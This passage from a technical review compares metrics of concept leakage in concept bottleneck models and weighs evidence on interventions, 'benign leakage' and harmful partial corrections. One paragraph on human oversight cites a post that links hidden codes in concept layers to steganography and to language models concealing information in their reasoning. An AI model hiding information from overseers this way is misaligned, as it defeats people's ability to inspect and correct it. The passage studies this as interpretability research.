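Success at detecting a planted leak is harder to generalise, because the experimenter's choice of leak largely decides which metric does well. OIS detects the banded scores because they encode other concepts, but it would miss a bit related only to the label, and both OIS and CTL would miss the split bit of Case C. Planted leaks also don't show which form of leakage is common in trained models.

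Synthetic data can also test whether a metric gives the right number of bits, but only if someone calculates the true value. Makonnen and colleagues' planted-leakage experiment tested only the trend. A complete test would also vary things other than leakage, such as concept accuracy or the correlation between concepts, and check that the metric stays constant. OIS and NIS would fail the concept accuracy test because random errors change both scores.

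### Predicting the response to corrections

Interventions offer a test on real models. An intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95% once all the concepts are correct, the corrections help. If it falls to 70%, the label predictor must have depended on something that the corrections removed or distorted.

Parisini and colleagues correlate each leakage metric with an intervention score, S_int, which summarises how a model's label predictions respond to corrections. The table gives the range of these correlations over eight datasets. A positive value means that models with more measured leakage tended to respond worse. The last column gives the squared correlations, which are the share of the variation in S_int that a straight-line relationship with the metric accounts for.

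| Metric | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 | 0.84 | 24–71% |
| ICL | 0.41 | 0.86 | 17–74% |
| OIS | −0.06 | 0.82 | 0–67% |

CTL and ICL predict the response to some extent on every dataset. OIS does about as well at its best, but has no predictive value on at least one dataset. These results are the best evidence that CTL and ICL measure something that matters in practice, although where their predictions are weakest, they leave at least three quarters of the variation unexplained.

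The correlations do not show that leakage causes the poor response. Lowering λ, the weight of the concept loss, tends to increase leakage, but it also makes concept predictions worse and moves the scores away from the clean values that an intervention supplies. If the models in a comparison differ in λ, any of these changes could be responsible.

Using interventions as the standard is also a problem in itself. Calculating CTL requires the true concepts, and anyone who has those can run the interventions directly. A leakage metric is therefore most valuable for detecting what interventions do not reveal, and a correlation with S_int cannot validate that use.

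### Leaky models that respond well

Good intervention results do not show that a model is free of leakage. They are easy to obtain with CUB's species-level annotations, because each species has its own list of concepts and the label predictor only has to match that list to the species. The Alignment Forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* makes this point about the original CBM results, although it treats accuracy with all concepts corrected as a reasonable test of whether a model understands concepts as people do.

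Espinosa Zarlenga gives a more striking example with an ordinary image classifier. He picked 22 neurons near its output, assigned each to a bird concept, and trained the network to predict the species when those neurons were set to the true concept values. The network had no concept loss and no bottleneck, so its other neurons could encode any information. Its accuracy still rose as he set more of the 22 neurons to their true values. The neurons' own activations also came to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81.

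CEMs are a problem for this measure because their S_int depends heavily on whether the label predictor was trained with corrected concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that CEM vectors tend to amplify leakage. A correction leaves much of the leaked information in place, yet CEMs respond well to corrections if their training included random ones. Espinosa Zarlenga found that CEMs trained without random corrections barely benefited even when all 112 CUB concepts were corrected.

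A poor response doesn't prove leakage either, because corrections can also create combinations of values that were rare in training.

### The case for benign leakage

The validation argument assumes that less leakage is better. The most serious challenge to this assumption is an ICML 2026 position paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, who was also lead author on the paper that introduced OIS and NIS. He argues that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage must be less accurate. The missing label information, I(*Y*;*X*|*C*), is by definition absent from the true concepts, so a model can use it only by passing it to the label predictor some other way.

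His proposal is to train for benign leakage, the kind that satisfies the sufficiency and localisation conditions described earlier. He adds a term to the usual losses:

L_int = average of −log P(*y* | true concepts filled in, everything else computed from the image).

This is the label loss after an intervention on every concept. Independent training is the extreme case, in which this term outweighs the others.

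He proves that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency under two assumptions. After an intervention, the label predictor must receive exactly the true concepts *C* and the residuals *R*, and it must be flexible enough to output the correct probabilities. The lowest possible loss is then H(*Y*|*C*,*R*) = H(*Y*|*C*) − I(*Y*;*R*|*C*). The first term depends only on the data, so lowering this minimum requires residuals that carry more information about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

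Localisation has no comparable guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where an intervention puts it is easier than encoding it again elsewhere. The classifier with 22 assigned neurons supports this idea but doesn't prove it.

L_int encourages a model to carry more label information beyond the true concepts, which increases conditional leakage when the representations include the residuals. It also improves the response to corrections, contrary to the validation argument, in which more leakage should worsen that response. On CUB with 22 concepts, the improvement described earlier for large hybrid CBMs also appeared in jointly trained logit CBMs and in CEMs trained without random corrections.

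The same pattern appeared on other datasets for models that keep their leaked information after an intervention, but not for every ordinary CBM. On a version of AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts, jointly trained CBMs with L_int started out more accurate than the independent CBM but lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected, because each correction erased the extra information in that concept's score.

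Espinosa Zarlenga also questions whether leakage makes a model less interpretable. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the hybrid CBM's label predictor with those of an independent CBM. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, about the same as two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01.

This shows that the two models rank the named concepts similarly, but not that they rely on them equally. The unlabelled activations have no fixed scale, so a large activation can have a big effect through a small weight, and 500 small contributions can add up. The hybrid model is much more accurate, so the unlabelled activations must matter a great deal here. Comparing contributions instead of weights would have tested reliance more directly.

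He also argues that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for an independently trained hard CBM. Its concept values and label predictor account for every prediction, including the mistakes, although they cannot explain the true label.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and a co-author of the CTL and ICL paper, Christopher Banerji, were among the authors of a follow-up that narrows the case for benign leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define intervention harm as the increase in average label loss after a correction:

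η(*S*) = (loss with the concepts in *S* corrected) − (loss with no corrections).

They distinguish harm after correcting every concept from harm after correcting only some, which is the more realistic case when a model has hundreds of concepts.

The main theorem shows that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, yet its harm can still be unlimited. The proof uses one known concept *C* and one missing concept *U*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. For example, the label could be *C* + 10*U*, with an encoder that mispredicts *C* 1% of the time. The residual is 1 if the *predicted* value of *C* differs from *U* and 0 if they match, so the label predictor can recover *U* by comparing the residual with that prediction.

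Before correction, the model always recovers *U*. When it mispredicts *C*, its answer is off by 1, so the average squared error is 0.01. If a person corrects *C*, the residual still refers to the old, wrong value. The comparison then gives the wrong *U*, the answer is off by 10, and the average squared error rises to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and the residual supplies 0.92 of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. The harm can be made arbitrarily large by replacing 10 with a larger number.

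The harm in this example comes from the size of the errors. If the four possible labels were categories, the model would be right 99% of the time both before and after the correction. Even then, correcting the concept would not help, so the theorem still shows that the two conditions do not guarantee useful interventions.

Verghese and colleagues then tested L_int on CUB, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss of hybrid CBMs by 0.0198 on average without an intervention loss, and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. But in 91.2% of the orders, the label loss was higher at some intermediate point than before any correction.

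They therefore added a second training penalty, L_mono, for any increase in the label loss when one more concept is corrected after a random set of others. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it was on average, because an order counts as harmful even if it increases the loss only slightly. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy in nats, an increase of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. The effect could be much worse for individual photographs, since 0.0054 is an average over all of them.

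The results also suggest another explanation for the correlations with S_int. Both kinds of harm were greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained, and Parisini and colleagues found that missing concepts usually increase CTL and ICL. An incomplete concept set could therefore produce high leakage scores and poor interventions at the same time. Comparing only models with the same concept set would remove this confounder.

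### Leakage and human oversight

The opposing argument is that people want a bottleneck for reasons other than corrections. Havasi and colleagues argue that with leakage, a supervisor can never be sure whether a high score means the concept is likely to be present or encodes something else. To understand why a small change in the "fur" score changes the prediction from cat to dog, the supervisor would need detailed knowledge of that encoder. Good results after a correction do not help a supervisor decide whether a correction is needed.

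The Alignment Forum post gives some evidence that such codes are systematic. In its experiments, CBMs trained end to end on CUB put extra information in the concept layer in very similar ways from run to run. Reinitialising only the concept outputs changed the code little, but reinitialising the whole network did change it. Most of the extra information seemed to be in low-entropy concepts, which are nearly always present or nearly always absent, so a person checking the scores would have little reason to look closely at them. The author connects this to steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking content, and to the worry that language models might hide information in their written reasoning.

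Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to go with a species, and that these can make a model unfair or unreliable on new data. He replies only that shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks. But a bottleneck is appealing because a person can see which evidence the model uses. If the missing label information includes a shortcut, L_int rewards the model for carrying the shortcut too.

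As a compromise, Havasi and colleagues keep the named concepts binary and put the extra information in a separate side channel. The model uses both when accuracy matters most. When a person needs a full account of the decision, a small additional network estimates what the side channel would typically contain given the named concepts, and the model uses that estimate instead of the side channel's actual contents. The supervisor can compare the two predictions for the same image to see whether the unnamed information changed the answer.

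## Whether the metrics agree

Even with unlimited data and perfect probes, leakage metrics can disagree because they define leakage differently. The table gives their exact values for the three cases worked out earlier. In Case A, one of two scores also encodes the other concept. In Case B, the only score encodes a hidden property instead of its concept. In Case C, each of two scores encodes its own concept and a hidden bit, and the two hidden bits together determine the label. The hidden properties are the nuisance factors for URR.

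| | Conditional leakage | CTL | ICL | OIS | URR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 bits | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.5 | no nuisance factor |
| Case B | 1 bit | 0 | only one concept | 1 | 100% |
| Case C | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Case A is the only clean model by conditional leakage and the only leaking one by CTL. Validating one metric against the other on these three models would give a correlation of −1, although both metrics' values are correct.

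Conditional leakage and URR agree in Case C only because the hidden bits matter for the label. If the scores encoded two properties unrelated to the label instead, URR would still be 100% but conditional leakage would be 0.

Trained models usually leak in several ways at once, so metrics with different definitions may still rank them similarly.

### OIS and CKA as substitutes for URR

URR requires annotated nuisance factors, which are unavailable in most applications. Almudévar and colleagues therefore tested whether metrics that need only the concepts could replace it. They used OIS, the DCI disentanglement score described earlier, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the representations are to the concept labels. In its linear form,

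CKA = ‖Cov(*C*,*Ĉ*)‖²_F / (‖Cov(*C*,*C*)‖_F · ‖Cov(*Ĉ*,*Ĉ*)‖_F),

where each Cov is a matrix of covariances. CKA is 1 if the representations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the labels, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

The table shows how strongly each metric's ranking of the models correlated with the ranking by URR. It gives absolute values because higher CKA and disentanglement were associated with lower URR.

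| Rank correlation with URR | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Disentanglement | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Almudévar and colleagues conclude that OIS and CKA predict nuisance information strongly and consistently, while disentanglement is a weaker predictor. AwA2 is an exception, with a near-perfect correlation for disentanglement and the weakest one for OIS (*p* = 0.07). But URR on AwA2 ranges only from 0.7% to 1.6%, with a spread of up to 0.5 points per model, so chance probably had a large effect on that ranking.

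The choice of models also makes the correlations look stronger than they are. The reported *p*-values match a comparison of eight models, and the study includes three versions of the minimal CBM, trained with different penalty strengths. These three have the lowest URR on every dataset, apart from a tie on CIFAR-10. Suppose all three are among the eight, and a metric ranks them correctly but orders the other five at random. The squared differences in rank then add up to 20 on average, which gives an expected rank correlation of

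1 − 6 × 20 / (8 × 63) = 0.76,

with a standard deviation of 0.12. All five OIS correlations are within 0.14 of this value. The results therefore show that OIS responds to the penalty, but they are weak evidence that it can distinguish, say, a CEM from an ordinary CBM. That may be enough for the use that Almudévar and colleagues propose, which is choosing the penalty strength when nobody has annotated the nuisance factors.

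Another problem with CKA is that it would rise under this penalty even if it were insensitive to leakage. The penalty is the mean squared error between each representation and a fixed target for its concept's value, so minimizing it directly makes the representations resemble the labels. CKA is also nearly insensitive to fine leaks. Linear CKA is 1 for pure scores, 0.998 for Case A, and 0.999 for Case C, where similarly small differences encode the hidden bits.

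OIS correlates with URR even though OIS probes predict only concepts, never nuisance factors. Concept errors cannot explain the correlation on MPI3D and 3dshapes, where every concept-trained model predicts all concepts correctly. The two metrics probably correlate because a representation with no limit on its content tends to pick up information about both other concepts and nuisance factors, and the penalty removes both together. The correlation could disappear in models that leak only one kind of information.

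### Why OIS can track URR but not interventions

Parisini and colleagues found OIS much less dependable as a predictor of how models respond to corrections, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.82. Their claim that CTL and ICL systematically outperform it across all datasets is true only of CTL, because OIS had a slightly higher correlation than ICL in three of the eight settings (both versions of dSprites and the version of 3dshapes with related concepts).

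These results do not contradict those of Almudévar and colleagues, mainly because the metrics were compared against different standards. URR itself predicts the response to interventions imperfectly, so even a metric that matched it exactly would do the same. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected concepts in their models, autoregressive CBMs and stochastic CBMs, which model dependencies between concepts, both responded better than ordinary CBMs despite a similar URR. Both kinds round their concept predictions after the layer at which URR is measured. Among the minimal CBMs, the strongest penalty gave the lowest URR, but the two weaker penalties gave better results under interventions, especially when only some concepts were corrected.

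Whether the metrics agree also depends on how much the compared models differ, because similar models are harder for a noisy metric to rank. Almudévar and colleagues compared very different designs, whose URR on MPI3D ranged from 0% to 43%, while Parisini and colleagues compared soft and logit CBMs trained with different concept-loss weights.

Noise also enters the two calculations differently. Parisini and colleagues evaluated each metric five times per model, fitted a normal distribution to the results, and drew 10,000 sets of values from these distributions. They calculated a correlation for each set and combined the correlations, which seems to retain the noise of a single evaluation. If OIS varied as much between evaluations of one model as it did between models, a true correlation of 0.8 would shrink to 0.8/√2 = 0.57. Averaging the five evaluations first would give about 0.73. The lower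 figure is the relevant one for someone who evaluates OIS only once, but it is weaker evidence of whether OIS measures the right quantity.

### Energy-based CBMs

*Measuring What Matters* reports CTL and ICL for four architectures on images of cartoon robots. The label is one of two robot types, and the concepts are body features such as head shape. The energy-based CBM had an ICL of 0.0000 and the near-zero CTL mentioned earlier, so it hardly leaked by these metrics. Each architecture was trained only once.

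Almudévar and colleagues found nearly the opposite on 3dshapes. The energy-based CBM had the highest URR of all their models there, at 47.1% for the background colours that help to predict the label and 46.4% for the object's orientation, which does not. On MPI3D, however, its URR was slightly lower than the ordinary CBM's for both kinds of nuisance factor.

The metrics probably conflict mainly because they were measured on different representations, though the datasets also differ. An energy-based CBM encodes the image once and uses this encoding to detect the concepts and, until someone intervenes, to predict the label. CTL and ICL test the predicted concepts, which the model does not use for that label prediction. URR was probably measured closer to the shared encoding. The metrics' definitions also contribute to the conflict, since leaked information about orientation would not raise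 CTL at any layer.

*Measuring What Matters* also includes a test that does not require choosing a layer. It intervenes on concepts using the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding does not change whether a concept is predicted to be present or absent, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the original representation. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the robots selected for intervention, averaged over different numbers of replaced concepts.

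| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after using its own answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The two models with the highest CTL lost the most accuracy, but CTL ranks the other two in the wrong order. The ordinary CBM lost nothing, presumably because its label predictor already receives rounded concepts and cannot use the extra information in the probabilities. The energy-based CBM lost 6 points because an intervention makes it predict the label from its concepts instead of from the image. In both cases, CTL measures a representation that the label predictor does not use.

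The test has its own weakness because the replacement may be a poor substitute. The probabilistic CBM replaces an image-based vector with a learned one for "present" or "absent". When its detector cannot recognise a concept, these two learned vectors are almost identical, so the replacement also discards the information about the concept itself. Some of the 17.7-point loss may therefore be unrelated to leakage.

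### Two representations inside one CEM

A CEM has both concept probabilities and concept vectors, so one can compare the two representations on the same model and data. In the CEMs that Parisini and colleagues tested, stronger concept supervision lowered CTL and ICL for the probabilities but made the vectors more informative about other concepts. They infer that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors, although real correlations between concepts could explain some of the increase in the vectors' information. Either way, a falling CTL for the probabilities is not evidence that the whole CEM is becoming purer, because the label predictor takes the vectors as input.

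Two probes can give different results even on the same vectors. The robots in *Measuring What Matters* have ten kinds of feet, five pointy and five flat, but the training images and concepts cover only six. For a robot with one of the other four kinds, every foot concept is absent. A probe trained on robots with these four kinds predicted from the CEM's foot vectors whether their feet were pointy, with at least 99% accuracy in each of four training runs. A probe trained on robots with the six familiar kinds reached 90%, 58%, 30% and 48% on the same task.

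The CEM's label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet. Across runs, the average gap between its logits for pointy and flat feet was 7.6 to 13.3 for familiar feet and 0.1 to 7.7 for unfamiliar ones. The vectors therefore encode the missing property, but often in a form that the label predictor has not learned to use. This disagreement comes from the estimator, specifically the examples used to train the probe. OIS and URR also train new probes, so they can count information that the model cannot use.

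### OIS and NIS on the same bird models

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports OIS and NIS for the same six kinds of CBM on CUB. The intervention-aware CEM scored worst on both, and the information penalty lowered both for every model. Across the six unpenalised models, the rank correlation between the published average OIS and NIS is 0.66. It falls to 0.40 without the soft joint CBM, whose values match those of the hand-made scores from 2023. Most of the OIS values are close enough that their order could easily change between runs. With a random half of the concepts removed, the correlation across all six models was 0.89.

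As noted earlier, the metrics disagree most clearly on the autoregressive CBM after concepts are removed. OIS roughly tripled for most models, so the slight fall in this model's NIS is unusual. The definition of the niche could explain the fall. An autoregressive CBM predicts each concept partly from earlier ones, so its scores may correlate with other concepts strongly enough to enter their niches, where NIS does not count them.

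Agreement between the two scores can also be misleading. Removing concepts gives the hard independent CBM no incentive to leak, yet its OIS rose from 3.8% to 12.3%, and its NIS also rose, as described earlier. Both scores were probably affected by something else, such as concept errors or the smaller number of concepts.

A third measure gave the opposite ranking. The paper estimated how much information the concepts carry about the image, I(*X*;*C*), which its penalty is supposed to reduce. For ordinary CBMs, the estimate was lower without the penalty, although the unpenalised models scored as leakier on OIS and NIS. The paper attributes the lower estimate to these models compressing too much and discarding useful features.

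The definitions can account for this without assuming an estimation error. Since the encoder sees only the image, and treating the concept as a property of the image,

I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*X*) = I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*c*ᵢ) + I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*X*|*c*ᵢ).

The first term on the right is the desired information about the concept, and the second is input excess. A perfect, pure score for a balanced concept carries 1 bit about the image. A poor score with 0.5 bits about its concept and 0.3 bits of other information carries 0.8 bits, so it is more compressed than the perfect score even though it leaks more.

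### Impurity scores and locality tests

Raman and colleagues, using synthetic images containing two shapes, found the widest gap between metrics. OIS was low at every encoder depth, and NIS was between 0.41 and 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 of a perfectly pure model. But locality leakage was high at every depth, and above 0.9 in the deepest encoders.

Both results can be correct because OIS and NIS use only images in the dataset, whereas the locality leakage test searches for altered ones. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 for a square on the left and 0 for a triangle, unless a particular noise pattern appears on the right. If no image in the dataset contains that pattern, the encoder's outputs match the concepts exactly and every information-based metric is 0, but locality leakage is 1 because the search can add the pattern.

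Raman and colleagues also looked for smaller alterations by penalising distance from the original image. Some slightly altered images still gave a locality leakage near 1, which makes the weakness more relevant to deliberate attacks. They then added residual connections, a side channel from image to label that others had proposed as a remedy for concept leakage, but locality leakage stayed near 1 for encoders with five and seven layers.

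The two kinds of metric rank three architectures in opposite orders. On the synthetic images, locality leakage was highest for the ordinary CBM, lower for the CEM and lowest for the probabilistic CBM, at 0.64. Among the same three designs in *Measuring What Matters*, the ordinary CBM had the lowest CTL and the probabilistic CBM the highest. The datasets differ, so these results are not directly comparable, but the ordinary CBM also did best in the masking test by Raman and colleagues. Masking an irrelevant region changed the probabilistic CBM's scores by 0.33, almost as much as the CEM's and far more than the ordinary CBM's.
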